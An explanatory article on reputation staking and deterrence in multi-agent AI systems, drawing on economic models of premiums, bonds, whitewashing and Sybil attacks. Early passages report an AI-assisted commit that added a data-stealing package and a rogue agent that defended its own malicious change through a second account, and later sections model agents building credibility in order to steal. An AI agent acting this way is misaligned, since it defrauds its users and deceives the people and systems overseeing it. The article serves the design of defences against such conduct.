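# Reputation as stake in multi-agent systems: deterring unreliable claims and risky actions

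## What it means to stake a reputation

An agent stakes its reputation when it makes a claim or takes a risky action knowing that its standing will fall if the claim proves false or the action goes badly. The agent may be a person, a company or a piece of software, and it often acts for a person or organisation called its principal. Reputation here means a summary of an agent's past conduct that others use to decide how to treat it. Sellers in online markets have long staked their reputations in this way, and designers now propose the same for AI agents that hire one another, share knowledge and handle money. The purpose is to penalise agents for careless and dishonest claims where nobody can check every claim beforehand.

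Suppose a software agent reviews code libraries, the ready-made components programmers use to build larger programs. It tells other agents that a library is safe, and ten of them install it. A week later, one of the ten discovers that the library sends passwords to a stranger's server. Something close to this happened in February 2026, when a change to an automated trading agent added a package that posed as a validation tool and stole sensitive data. Anthropic's Claude Opus model reportedly co-authored the change, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets*.

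### From claim to penalty

The false report can have consequences for the reviewing agent only if the agent has an identity that lasts from one claim to the next, such as an account or a cryptographic key. Otherwise nobody can connect the report to the agent's earlier or later actions. A party that can open accounts freely can also vouch for itself. In July 2026, an AI agent under test used a second account to defend its own malicious code change, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

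An agent's identity carries a record, and *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a simple one for a knowledge base that many AI agents write and review together. Each agent starts with two counts, both at 1. The first rises by one when the agent has a contribution accepted or votes with the side that prevails. The second rises by one when the agent has a contribution rejected, votes with the losing side or receives a sanction. The score is the first count divided by the sum of both. An agent with eight successes and no failures scores 9/10, or 0.90, and a single failure lowers its score to 9/11, about 0.82. For an agent with 98 successes and no failures, the same mistake would lower the score only from 0.99 to 0.98, so an established agent loses far less reputation from one failure than a relative newcomer does.

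In Johnson's design, the agent then submits its claim, here "this library is safe", as an entry. The entry is accepted if no eligible agent objects within a set time, such as three hours, or six for a sensitive topic. An objection leads to a discussion and a vote in which reviewers with better records count for more. A trusted agent can still dispute an accepted entry, and a panel that excludes the original reviewers then decides whether to keep it. An agent that files a frivolous dispute loses reputation.

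The panel's decision is the resolution, the step that determines whether a claim was right or an action went well. It can differ from the ground truth, the actual facts. If nobody looks inside the library, the entry stands and the reviewing agent keeps its score even though the claim was false. Johnson concedes that the protocol cannot detect a plausible falsehood from an agent that has followed every procedure. A panel can also wrongly withdraw a true entry and penalise the agent that wrote it.

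When a resolution goes against the agent, the penalty in this design is a higher count of failures. The lower score harms the agent only once others act on it, by no longer installing libraries on its word, discounting its votes, or barring it from reviewing. This change in treatment completes the cycle, and an agent with something to lose would want to avoid it.

### Implicit and explicit stakes

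The agent that vouched for the library deposited nothing, but its standing fell after its claim proved wrong. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, a comparison of how AI agents can come to trust one another, Hu and Rong (2025) call this kind of reputation an implicit stake. An agent that values its standing already has a reason to avoid misconduct.

In the explicit form, an agent locks a stated number of reputation points behind a claim before anyone knows whether the claim holds. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, designs such a scheme for a network where researchers publish papers and assess each other's work. An assessor can lock at most a tenth of their free points behind each judgement. Someone with 1,000 free points can put 100 behind the judgement that a paper is good and then, with 900 left, at most 90 behind the next judgement.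 The points stay locked for up to one or two years while researchers outside the assessor's own circle cite the paper, try to replicate it or ignore it. The system then compares the paper's reception with a forecast recorded at the start, so praise for work that everyone expected to do well earns nothing. At Prost's provisional settings, the worst possible result destroys 40 of the 100 points. The system settles the stake early if the evidence is clear, and returns all 100 points if too few independent readers have opened the paper by the deadline.

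Prost has specified this scheme but not built it. In simulations on synthetic data, the system rarely settled criticism because criticised papers get few readers, which leaves little evidence. A critic who expects to usually get the whole stake back risks little, however many points the rules require.

Explicit stakes can back actions as well as statements. On Colony, a platform where groups run shared projects and budgets, almost every action requires a member to stake reputation. Creating or funding a task requires only a small stake, and creating a new division of the organisation requires a larger one. Another member can object, and the person who acted may then lose the staked reputation or gain from the objection. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes reputation staking for a publishing system in which AI agents write and review research. Those who vouch for a paper would lose reputation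 if its recorded reasoning turned out to be padding. That part of the system, too, exists only as a design.

A fixed deduction of reputation for speaking is not a stake, because it is the same whether the speaker is right or wrong. On the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, for example, a user who votes against an answer loses one reputation point, and, as Prost observes, the site never checks later whether the vote was justified. The deduction discourages idle votes but gives the voter no extra reason to be right.

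An agent that locks points knows the formal penalty before it speaks, and listeners can see how much it was willing to risk. The agent still has an implicit stake as well, because people who see it lose 40 points may also stop listening to it, and that loss could be much larger.

### What an agent can lose

A failed claim can cost an agent four kinds of benefit, and each depends on a different party to carry out the penalty.

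| What the agent loses | What happens | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Future work | Customers send fewer or smaller jobs | Customers, who must consult the record before they choose |
| Weight in group decisions | The agent's votes count for less | The system that counts the votes |
| Permissions | The agent may no longer review, dispute or spend | Whoever controls access |
| Locked points | The ledger deletes some of them | Whoever resolves the claim, and the operator of the ledger |

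Losing future work is the least certain of these penalties, because many separate customers have to impose it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) treat reputation as capital that is valuable because it attracts business. A good score brings more work when it is based on a long record than on a few jobs. This capital has value only as long as customers consider past conduct. If they pick the cheapest supplier regardless, a supplier with a ruined record loses no work because of it. Similarly, deleting points is a penalty only where points bring work, votes or access.

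A system can take away an agent's votes and permissions without waiting for customers to act. Johnson gives a reason to prefer such penalties for AI agents. Many of them keep no memory between sessions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may not know about it in the next. The sanction can't teach that agent anything, but restricting its access still limits the damage it can do. At the higher levels of sanction, Johnson's protocol also notifies the operator, who can pause or repair the agent. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that nobody can shame a software agent into compliance, imprison it or meaningfully fine it. Where the threat of a lower reputation does deter, it may do so through the operator, who loses the agent's earnings and can change how the agent works. Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never triggered the graduated sanctions, so it provides no evidence about their effect.

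Designers can combine several losses. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a design for groups of language-model agents in which an agent caught giving dishonest feedback about others loses part of its deposit, some of its reputation and its place in future coalitions.

How much an agent loses by failing also depends on how widely its record applies. *AgentReputation* (2026), a framework for AI agents that do software work, requires different tasks to be treated separately, so that skill in debugging does not pass for reliability in security audits. Xu likewise wants a separate profile for each type of task. Separate records give customers better information but shrink the stake. The agent that misjudged the library would lose security work and keep all its debugging work. Colony takes a middle course, in which reputation that a member earns in one division also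 counts in the larger divisions that contain it.

### Reputation compared with a money bond

The usual alternative is a money bond. The agent deposits funds, and the system slashes (takes away) some or all of them if a failure comes to light and the resolution goes against the agent. Anyone with funds can post a bond, including a newcomer with no history. Hu and Rong warn that high bonds favour wealthy participants and may concentrate the market in their hands. Agents without money can stake reputation, and Xu suggests it as collateral for AI agents that own no assets, but it shuts out those without a record. Prost expects that criticism could become a privilege of people with reputation to spare, and proposes giving members in the lower half of the ranking two criticisms a year with a cap on their losses.

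Bonds also tie up capital. Gatta and colleagues model a deposit proportional to the business an agent handles. At a rate of 20%, an agent entrusted with $10,000 would have to set aside $2,000. It cannot use that money elsewhere, which makes honest work less profitable. A reputational stake needs no cash, but its value is harder to establish. An agent that loses its reputation loses continuation value, the future benefit it expects from keeping its present standing. An agent has little continuation value if it is about to leave the market or can easily return under a new name.

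Designers of reputation systems usually try to make reputation non-transferable, unlike money. Tying a reputation to a cryptographic key stops its owner from moving points to another account, but the owner can still sell the key. *Fortytwo* (2025), a system in which AI models rank one another's answers, uses such keys, so its conclusion that nobody can buy a reputation is too strong. Prost lists the purchase of established identities among the attacks that a reputation system has to withstand.

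Losing reputation and losing a bond differ most in their effect on the victims. The ten agents that installed the bad library recover nothing when the reviewer's score falls. A slashed bond leaves money to distribute, and Hu and Rong recommend paying it to the affected users or to those who verify claims. People who profit from a penalty may try to cause one, so Hu and Rong would slash only for faults that others can reproduce and check. Prost's system destroys lost points instead of giving them to anyone, which removes the motive to provoke failures and stops two colluding accounts from passing reputation between them through deliberate losses.

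A system can require members to stake both tokens and reputation. In Colony, members who back the losing side of a dispute lose part of the tokens they staked and the same percentage of the reputation that the stake required. For example, someone who gets back 70% of the tokens loses 30% of that reputation.

### The basic deterrence condition

A stake deters misconduct if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the gain. Suppose the reviewing agent saves 5 units of computing cost by approving libraries without reading them, and a failed claim would cost it 40 units of future income. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss is 4, so the agent gains by approving carelessly. At 20% the expected loss is 8, and the agent does better to read the code. The agent breaks even at 12.5%. A designer who cannot raise the chance above 10% would have to raise the loss above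 50.

An agent that approves a library without reading it is caught only if the library is unsafe and users discover the problem. If a quarter of unread libraries are unsafe and users discover 40% of the unsafe ones, the agent faces a 10% chance of a penalty. If users discovered 80%, that chance would double, which would raise the expected penalty as much as doubling the penalty itself.

Honest agents sometimes suffer penalties as well, and this weakens deterrence. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) builds the complication into its condition for a provider who posts a deposit. Let S be the deposit, λ the share of it that the system slashes, Δ the cost a provider saves by cheating, and ε the amount by which cheating raises the chance of a penalty. The provider complies if

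ε × λS ≥ Δ.

Deterrence depends on how much carelessness raises the chance of a penalty. If careful reviewers miss enough flaws to face a 10% chance of a penalty and careless ones face 20%, carelessness adds ten percentage points. With a loss of 40, the expected extra loss is again 4. This is less than the 5 units a reviewer saves by being careless, so the stake that seemed sufficient fails to deter.

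When cheating is hard to detect, ε is small and the necessary deposit becomes very large. At one percentage point, deterring a gain of 5 requires a potential loss of 500. In the same work, reputation can replace much or all of that deposit when providers expect to keep dealing with the system. *AME* (2026), which models payments to contributors in markets for generative AI, similarly finds that the required deposit shrinks as the future revenue a detected cheat would forfeit grows. In the library example, with a 10% chance of being caught, the total loss must exceed 50, so a reputation worth 40 reduces the required bond to slightly more than 10.

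All of this assumes that the agent or its principal weighs gains against losses. Hu and Rong point out that a stake does little to deter an attacker who is willing to lose it to cause damage, and that a later penalty cannot undo a single catastrophic action.

The gain from a false claim tends to grow with the size of the transaction, so a given reputation can back claims only up to a limit. Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a proposed standard for registries of AI agents, therefore ties the level of security to the value at risk. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) derives such a limit for sellers in an online market. Suppose a seller's reputation is worth 40 and a false description would destroy half of it, a loss of 20. If buyers who know nothing about an item think it 60% likely to be good, they will pay 60% of the price of a good item, so describing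 a bad item as good gains the seller the other 40%. That gain is smaller than the loss as long as the price of a good item is below 50. Above 50, buyers can't rely on the seller's description alone, but a grade from a third party can take its place.

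## Models of when losing a reputation deters misconduct

The 40 units of future income that the code-reviewing agent stood to lose were an assumption. Economic models explain where such a sum comes from and when it is large enough to deter misconduct. An agent has future profit to lose only if its customers pay more than the work costs. If competition has pushed the fee for a review down to the cost of reading the code, the agent makes no profit on the next job and loses nothing when its customers leave.

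### A price premium as a bond

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies firms that promise high quality where no court enforces the promise. Buyers know prices and production costs, but before buying they can tell only whether a product meets some minimum quality. Buyers share information freely, so a firm that passes off one bad product as a good one loses all its high-quality business by the next period. The firm cannot return to the industry under a new name.

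Even under these conditions, which favour reputation about as much as any could, firms cheat if the price of a good product only just covers its cost. A cheating firm makes an extra profit for one period and loses no future profit, because honest sales would have earned it none. Buyers foresee this and will pay only for the minimum quality, so no firm makes the better product.

A price above cost deters a firm from cheating, because the firm collects the premium only while it keeps its promise. Klein and Leffler call the premium "protection money" that consumers pay. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm stays honest if cheating for one period would earn it less than 21 times the profit from one period of honest trade.

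Raising the price also raises the gain from cheating, since the cheat collects the premium too and has a reason to sell as much as possible before buyers find out. At 5% interest, the premium can still deter cheating unless the cheat can increase output by more than 20 times the firm's honest output. Klein and Leffler consider larger increases exceptional, because production costs usually rise steeply with output. This argument is weaker for software agents, which can often take on thousands of extra customers at little additional cost.

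The premium attracts new firms, but they cannot compete by cutting the price, because buyers would take a lower price as a sign of low quality. Instead, firms spend money on things that become worthless if they cheat, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. In the end, the premium provides only a normal return on the spending.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculated how large the premium has to be. In the simplest version, each seller makes one item per period, and buyers expect it to match the quality of the seller's previous item. The price of an item of quality q is

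p(q) = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)].

Here c(q) is the cost of making an item of quality q, q₀ is the lowest quality the law allows, and r is the interest rate for one period. The expression in brackets is what a seller saves by delivering the worst legal item instead of the promised one. The premium equals one period's interest on that saving.

Shapiro derives the formula from two conditions on the price. The price must be high enough that an established seller earns at least as much by staying honest as by cheating once and leaving, and low enough that a newcomer cannot profit simply by entering. The minimum and maximum are equal, so only one price meets both conditions.

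Suppose a good item costs 10 to make, the worst legal item costs 6, and the interest rate is 10%. The premium over cost is 0.40, so the price of a good item is 10.40. A seller who cheats once and leaves makes 10.40 − 6 = 4.40. An honest seller makes 0.40 now and in every later period, which is also worth 4.40 today. A newcomer has no record, so it has to sell its first good item for 6 and loses 4. The later premiums of 0.40 are a 10% return on that loss, so they repay the cost of building a reputation but provide no extra profit.

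The 4% premium is enough only if buyers discover every bad item immediately. Shapiro finds that the effective r rises if defects take longer to appear, if buyers revise their opinions slowly or if they buy rarely. If each bad item had only a 10% chance of being discovered, a cheat could expect to sell about ten before losing its reputation, and the premium would have to be ten times as large, at 4.00. Raising the minimum standard lowers the premium. If the worst legal item cost 8 to make, the original premium would halve to 0.20. An automatic test that every code review had to pass would work the same way, by limiting how much effort a careless reviewer could save.

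Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that when sellers choose their quality once and for all, delay also leads them to choose lower quality than they would if buyers could see it before buying.

No premium is large enough to deter cheating if everyone knows when the firm will close. In the last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers, expecting this, pay only for minimum quality. With no premium to lose in the last period, the firm also cheats in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler point out that this happens only if the closing date is known. If buyers know only that firms close eventually, a premium can still keep most firms honest. An AI agent with a published retirement date would be in the same position as a firm with a known closing date.

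### An agent that can steal what customers entrust to it

A seller who cheats in Shapiro's market gains the difference in cost between a good item and a bad one. An agent that trades or makes purchases for its customers can also steal their money, and customers entrust more money to an agent with a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues built their 2026 model around this possibility.

The model describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level, F, is the agent's average rating. Maturity, M, measures how much recent evidence supports that rating, so an agent with a perfect score from three jobs has a high F and a low M. Together they determine v, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in one period. An agent with no track record or the worst possible rating gets no business.

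| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main simulations |
|---|---|---|
| v | Volume of business per period | √(F × M) |
| f | Share of the volume that an honest agent earns as fees | 0.06 |
| θ | Share of the volume that the agent can steal | 0.7 |
| β | Discount factor, the present value of 1 unit of income next period | Varies |
| s | Stake share, the deposit as a share of the volume | Varies |
| a | Cost per period of locking up 1 unit of capital | Varies |
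| K | Cost of getting back into business after a theft | 0.05 |

In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. An honest agent also decides how much effort to put into the quality of its work. Effort costs money now and improves the rating later. If the cost of locked capital is proportional to the deposit, the two choices are worth

honest value = fv − asv − cost of effort + β × (value of the updated reputation)

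deviating value = (θ − s)v − K + β × (value of the penalised reputation).

An agent that steals loses the period's fee and its whole deposit, and continues from a worse position. In the main version of the model, it restarts under a new identity with F and M both at 0.01. The value of either future assumes that the agent makes its best choices from then on, which may include a later theft. Gatta and colleagues define the temptation as the value of stealing minus the value of staying honest. The agent steals when the temptation is positive.

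### Why a better reputation can increase temptation

Reputation enters both values. A larger volume means more future fees for the agent to lose, and it also means more money within reach today. The balance is easiest to see when reputations change very slowly. In the limiting case, an honest agent keeps the same volume for good and has no reason to spend money on improving its rating. Without a stake, it earns fv in every period, which is worth fv/(1 − β) today. If it steals, it gets θv once, plus or minus an amount that has nothing to do with its old reputation, because every thief restarts from the same point. Each additional unit of volume therefore adds f/(1 − β) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of stealing. Temptation grows with reputation when

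θ(1 − β) > f.

In the table, 70% of the volume is open to theft and the fee is 6%. At a discount factor of 0.95, a fee of 0.06 in every period is worth 0.06/0.05 = 1.20 today. That is more than the 0.70 the agent could steal, so a better reputation strengthens the reason to be honest. At 0.90, the same fees are worth only 0.60, so a better reputation makes theft more attractive. The effect reverses at a discount factor of about 0.914.

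For reputation to discipline the agent, its fee has to exceed a fraction 1 − β of what it could steal from each unit of business, where β is the discount factor. This condition is close to Shapiro's premium. If the agent could steal 70% of each unit, the fee would have to be above 3.5% at a discount factor of 0.95 and above 7% at 0.90. Gatta and colleagues link the discount factor to how often customers arrive, since an agent with frequent jobs waits less for its next fee. The chance of being shut down also affects the discount factor. An agent with a 10% chance of retirement in each period has a discount factor of at most 0.90, however patient its operator is.

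A stake can reverse the result. Suppose the agent has to deposit 20% of its volume and locking up capital costs 2% per period. Stealing a unit of volume now brings in only 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Honest work earns 0.06 − 0.004 = 0.056 per period, which is worth 0.56 at a discount factor of 0.90. Honesty is again worth more for each additional unit, so a better reputation once more strengthens discipline. In general, temptation grows with reputation when

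(θ − s)(1 − β) > f − as.

These conditions give only the direction in which temptation moves. Whether the agent actually steals depends on the whole comparison, including the cost of re-entry and the value of starting again. With the re-entry cost and starting position from the main simulations, the formulas for very slow updating give these values:

| Discount factor and stake | Volume | Value of honest work | Value of stealing |
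|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, no stake | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.95, no stake | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.90, no stake | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.90, no stake | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.90, stake of 20% | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.90, stake of 20% | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

At a discount factor of 0.90 and without a deposit, the agent stays honest when its business volume is 0.2 and steals when it is 1. Honesty and theft are equally good for the agent at a volume of about 0.45. An exposure limit below that level would therefore keep it honest without a deposit, but customers would have to entrust less business to a well-regarded agent than they otherwise would.

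Temptation can also rise with reputation without ever leading to theft. If re-entry cost 0.15 instead of 0.05, stealing would be profitable only above a volume of about 1.45, and the largest possible volume is 1. Conversely, at a discount factor of 0.95, reputation strengthens discipline, but if re-entry were free, agents with volumes below about 0.27 would still gain by stealing. They have little to lose and can repeatedly steal small amounts under new identities.

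### When the cost of a stake cancels its effect

Each extra unit of deposit takes 1 unit from a thief once, but it costs an honest agent a per period in locked capital, or a/(1 − β) in present value, where β is the discount factor. If a exceeds 1 − β, the honest agent loses more than the thief, and a larger deposit weakens the deterrent effect of a better reputation. This happens only if capital costs more than 10% per period at a discount factor of 0.90, or more than 5% at 0.95. As the cost of capital rises, larger deposits therefore start to weaken this effect first for the most patient agents, who are the ones reputation deters best.

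The cost of a deposit depends on which asset the agent must lock up. Gatta and colleagues observe that stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, are costly to lock up because their owner could otherwise lend them for interest. An asset with few other uses costs less to lock up, and a system can reduce the cost further by paying interest on deposits.

Expensive capital can make stealing more tempting without making an honest agent steal. In the limiting case of very slow updating, a larger stake never makes stealing pay at a reputation where it otherwise wouldn't. The proof assumes that the cost of capital, a, is less than the fee, f, so honest work is always profitable. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when deposits cost more than the agent earns, but they expect that such large stakes could defeat their purpose.

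A stake can also lower the quality of honest work. The paper proves that, for an agent that never steals, the best level of effort stays the same or falls as the required stake rises, because each additional customer brings in less profit. Effort also stays the same or falls as the agent's rating improves, because a further improvement attracts less new business. A longer record has the opposite effect, because a good rating is worth more when more evidence supports it. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that still prevents theft.

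### Keeping the old identity or starting again

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, on a grid of 300 ratings by 300 levels of maturity, and measured the share of combinations where stealing is the better choice. They compared two consequences of a theft. In one, the agent has to start again with a new identity. In the other, it keeps its identity and receives the worst possible feedback for that period.

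The share was generally smaller when the thief had to start again, even though a new identity is usually thought of as an escape from punishment. In the model, an agent that keeps its identity also keeps its long record, so a single bad rating does little damage. If the latest feedback makes up a tenth of the score, a theft lowers a rating of 0.90 to 0.81, and an agent with a fully mature record loses only about 5% of its volume. If it had to start again, it would lose almost all of it. Larger stakes and higher discount factors also generally reduced the share.

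The comparison is limited because the simulated agent cannot choose between the penalty and a fresh start. A real agent might keep its old identity when the penalty is mild and abandon it when the penalty is severe. Making the penalty for a theft harsher than a fresh start would then achieve nothing, unless the system could also make fresh starts less attractive.

The simple formulas become less accurate as reputations change faster. When each period's feedback makes up a thousandth of the score, the reputation at which stealing becomes profitable almost matches the formula. The gap widens as that weight rises towards a fifth, and the temptation to steal may rise with reputation in one range and fall in another. The condition θ(1 − β) > f is therefore more useful for agents with long, slow-moving records than for systems in which a few recent jobs dominate the score.

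### What the model assumes about detection

Every theft in the model leads to the penalised state, and the thief always loses its deposit and good position. The chance of being caught, a key part of the basic deterrence condition, is therefore effectively 100%. This assumption fits an agent that disappears with its customers' money much better than it fits a careless code review, because nobody may ever discover the flaw the review missed.

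The difference can reverse the result. At a discount factor of 0.95 and a volume of 1, an honest agent's prospects are worth 1.20, while theft is worth only 0.66 if the penalty is certain. But if half of all thefts go unnoticed and leave the agent's reputation untouched, an agent that steals until it is caught can expect about 1.30, more than it would earn honestly.

Gatta and colleagues also replace individual ratings with their average effect, so an honest agent never suffers from bad luck or a malicious review. Customers respond to the score in a fixed way and do not become suspicious of agents whose temptation is high. Agents cannot buy good ratings or invent customers to produce them. Gatta and colleagues leave random feedback, strategic reviewers and tests against data from real agent markets for later work. Until someone runs those tests, the 70% and the 6% are illustrations, and a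 designer would have to estimate both for the service in question. An agent that only gives advice may have nothing to steal, while one that controls a customer's account may be able to take everything in it.

### Building credibility in order to spend it

A forward-looking agent may plan its theft long in advance. At a discount factor of 0.90 and without a stake, an agent with a volume of 0.2 has good reason to work honestly. As its record grows, its volume can pass 0.45, and stealing then becomes the better choice by the same calculation. An ordinary interest in money is enough to motivate the theft, without any hidden malice. Customers would see an unbroken record of good service until the theft.

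In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models situations in which someone must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. That person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information or by performing useful services. This credibility can support a long relationship without a binding contract, but Sobel also identifies situations in which the person benefits from exploiting it.

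An adviser who intends to deceive therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while. A malicious code reviewer might assess fifty libraries correctly so that customers believe its false report on the fifty-first. The fifty correct reports still help those customers, and if producing them took a lot of work, the deception may not be worth the effort.

The danger is greater when credibility is easy to acquire. Johnson's simple score, for example, counts each accepted contribution equally, so an agent could reach 0.99 by submitting 98 trivial but correct entries. If each entry took 0.1 units of computing, the whole reputation would take less than 10 units to build, and the gain from a single false claim worth 50 would more than outweigh that. Sobel's word "valuable" matters here because a record of accurate claims about unimportant things shows that an agent can be accurate, but is weak evidence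 of how it will behave when it could gain a great deal from lying.

### Why reputations fade when conduct is hard to see

An agent can end its reputation suddenly by stealing, or use it up gradually through small lapses that customers can't distinguish from bad luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that, when customers can't make this distinction, an agent cannot permanently keep a reputation for acting against its immediate interest.

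Their leading example can be described as a market in which a seller deals with a long line of buyers, each of whom buys once and can see all earlier results. When buyers trust the seller, it earns 2 by working carefully and 3 by cutting corners. When they do not, it earns 0 by working carefully and 1 by cutting corners. Cutting corners therefore always earns 1 more on the current sale. Buyers never observe the seller's effort. They see only the result, which is more often good after careful work but can be good or bad in either case. At the start, buyers think the seller may be committed, meaning that it always works carefully. Otherwise it is strategic and does whatever earns it the most over time.

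Cripps and colleagues show that buyers of a strategic seller will, with probability 1, eventually become almost certain that it is strategic. Once buyers are confident in the seller, one bad result hardly changes their opinion, so the seller can lower its quality once with almost no damage to its reputation. But it has the same incentive the next time, and buyers eventually recognize the pattern of lapses.

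Suppose that careful reviewers miss a flaw in 10% of libraries and reviewers who sometimes cut corners miss one in 12%. Customers who are 90% sure that a reviewer is careful will still be 88% sure after one failure. After 3,000 reviews with 360 failures (12%), they should be less than 2% sure. Each failure damaged the reputation only slightly, so it did little to deter the next one.

The theorem describes the long run but doesn't specify how long a reputation lasts. Early in the relationship, the reputation can be very valuable. A patient enough seller can expect an average payoff close to 2, as if buyers were certain that it would always be careful. If the reputation takes 3,000 jobs to wear away, the agent may well go out of use before then.

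Customers can also influence a seller after they have learned what kind it is, by making their trust depend on recent results. Suppose careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 30%. A patient seller whom everyone knows to be strategic can still earn up to about 1.83 on average, compared with 1 if nobody ever trusts it. In one simple equilibrium that reaches this figure, the seller works carefully half the time, and customers always trust it after a good result and less often after a bad one. Klein and Leffler's premium works in the same way, and it deters even firms that everyone knows to be interested only in money.

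Better monitoring can preserve a reputation for good conduct. If buyers could see effort directly, a single lapse would reveal that the seller was not the committed type. The seller could then lose their trust, so it would have a strong reason never to lapse. For cases where conduct remains hard to see, Cripps and colleagues point to models in which the seller's type can change over time. Buyers in those models never become certain of the seller's type, so recent results continue to matter. These models may fit AI agents well, since an operator can replace the underlying model while the agent keeps its name and record.

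## Models of agents that can change identity

An operator can replace the model behind an agent while keeping the name, or keep the model and change the name. If anyone can open a new account for free, a penalty on the old account lasts only until the agent registers again. Economists call this whitewashing. Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheating firm could not return under another name, while Gatta and colleagues allowed it to return at a fixed cost.

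In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once to distort ratings or votes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that registers identities A, B and C and uses each to report good dealings with its main identity, D. Anyone who checks D's record sees a supplier with several satisfied customers, and the invented praise makes the real complaints easy to miss. The agent could also use these identities to ruin a competitor's reputation by filing false complaints.

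Johnson's simple score starts with one success and one failure. If any account could add to these counts, an agent could use fake accounts to raise its own score or lower a competitor's. An agent with one real failure scores about 0.33, and 97 invented successes would raise that to 0.98. A competitor with eight real successes scores 0.90, and nine invented failures would lower that to about 0.47. Giving newcomers a low starting score makes whitewashing less attractive but doesn't stop this attack, because fake accounts can raise one another's scores.

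Douceur, who introduced the Sybil attack in 2002, showed that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot in general prevent it. Prost cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function is safe from fake identities. Such a function depends only on the pattern of ratings, so an attacker could in principle copy the whole network with fake accounts, and the copied accounts would get the same scores as the originals. Some asymmetric functions are safe. One way to make a function asymmetric is to measure trust outwards from accounts known to be honest. Practical methods of this kind assume that fake accounts have few links to honest ones, and attacks at the edge of the network can defeat some of these methods.

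### A game among strangers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models whitewashing as a repeated game. In each period, the members of a large community are paired at random, and each member either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. Cheating earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. After each period, a fixed share of members leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an existing member using a new identifier.

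If members had to keep their identifiers, a mild rule would sustain cooperation: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period. With 10% turnover, a cheat gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of staying and losing 2 in the next period, an expected loss of 1.8. If members can change identifiers freely, the cheat comes back as a newcomer and loses nothing.

Members of the community could threaten to cheat forever after a single offence by anyone. This deters cheating as long as nobody makes a mistake, but one wrong keystroke, dropped connection or malicious member would end cooperation permanently.

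### What newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick's more robust solution is a convention they call "paying your dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, and the newcomers have to cooperate anyway. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two established members. Members who break these rules lose their standing, and their best option is then to return under a new identifier and be treated as newcomers again.

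Established members need to exploit newcomers only in some periods, which a public random signal selects. In a very large community with very few mistakes, the necessary share of periods is 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)), where α is the turnover. At 10% turnover, this share is about 58.5%.

A newcomer who meets an established member in such a period knows what is coming. Cooperating means losing 1, and cheating back would bring the result up to 0, a gain of 1. But a newcomer who cheats has to start again in the next period. If dues apply then, someone who is still a newcomer gets −1 instead of 1 from an established partner, and 1 instead of 2 from another newcomer. Since 90% of partners are established, the average disadvantage is 1.9. The newcomer also has a 10% chance of leaving before it matters, so the expected loss is

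0.9 × 0.585 × 1.9 = 1.00.

This just cancels the gain. Established members who consider cheating each other face the same comparison. A newcomer's average payoff is about −0.05 in the first period, while an established member's is about 1.06 per period.

Each time an established member exploits a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 compared with mutual cooperation and the other gains only 1, so the community loses 1. The loss per member and period is α/(2 − α), compared with a payoff of 1 under full cooperation. It depends heavily on turnover:

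| Turnover per period | Average stay | Periods in which newcomers pay dues | Share of the community's payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 periods | 52% | 1% |
| 10% | 10 periods | 58% | 5% |
| 25% | 4 periods | 76% | 14% |

A market in which most agents disappear after a few jobs would resemble the last row. Dues usually take milder forms than outright cheating. On eBay, a seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and new sellers may have to accept lower prices. In online trading of cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation sends a card first and hopes the other will send one back.

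### Why no other rule does much better

Dues punish people who have done nothing wrong. A community could waive the dues whenever nobody cheated in the previous period, but with 1,000 members and an error rate of 1%, only about one period in 23,000 passes without an error.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which established members exploit newcomers, provided the community is large, mistakes are rare but never stop, and turnover is below 30%. Established members must do better than newcomers by a minimum amount, or they would gain by cheating and starting again under a new identity. Collective punishment cannot replace this gap, because one person's offence hardly changes the number of offences in a large community. Exploiting newcomers creates the gap with the least waste, because established members receive part of what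 the newcomers lose. Restricting newcomers to low-value dealings would waste more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

That last conclusion may not carry over to AI agents. All members in the model are equally capable, so reputation serves only to motivate good conduct. A customer who does not know whether a new agent is competent has another reason to start it on small jobs.

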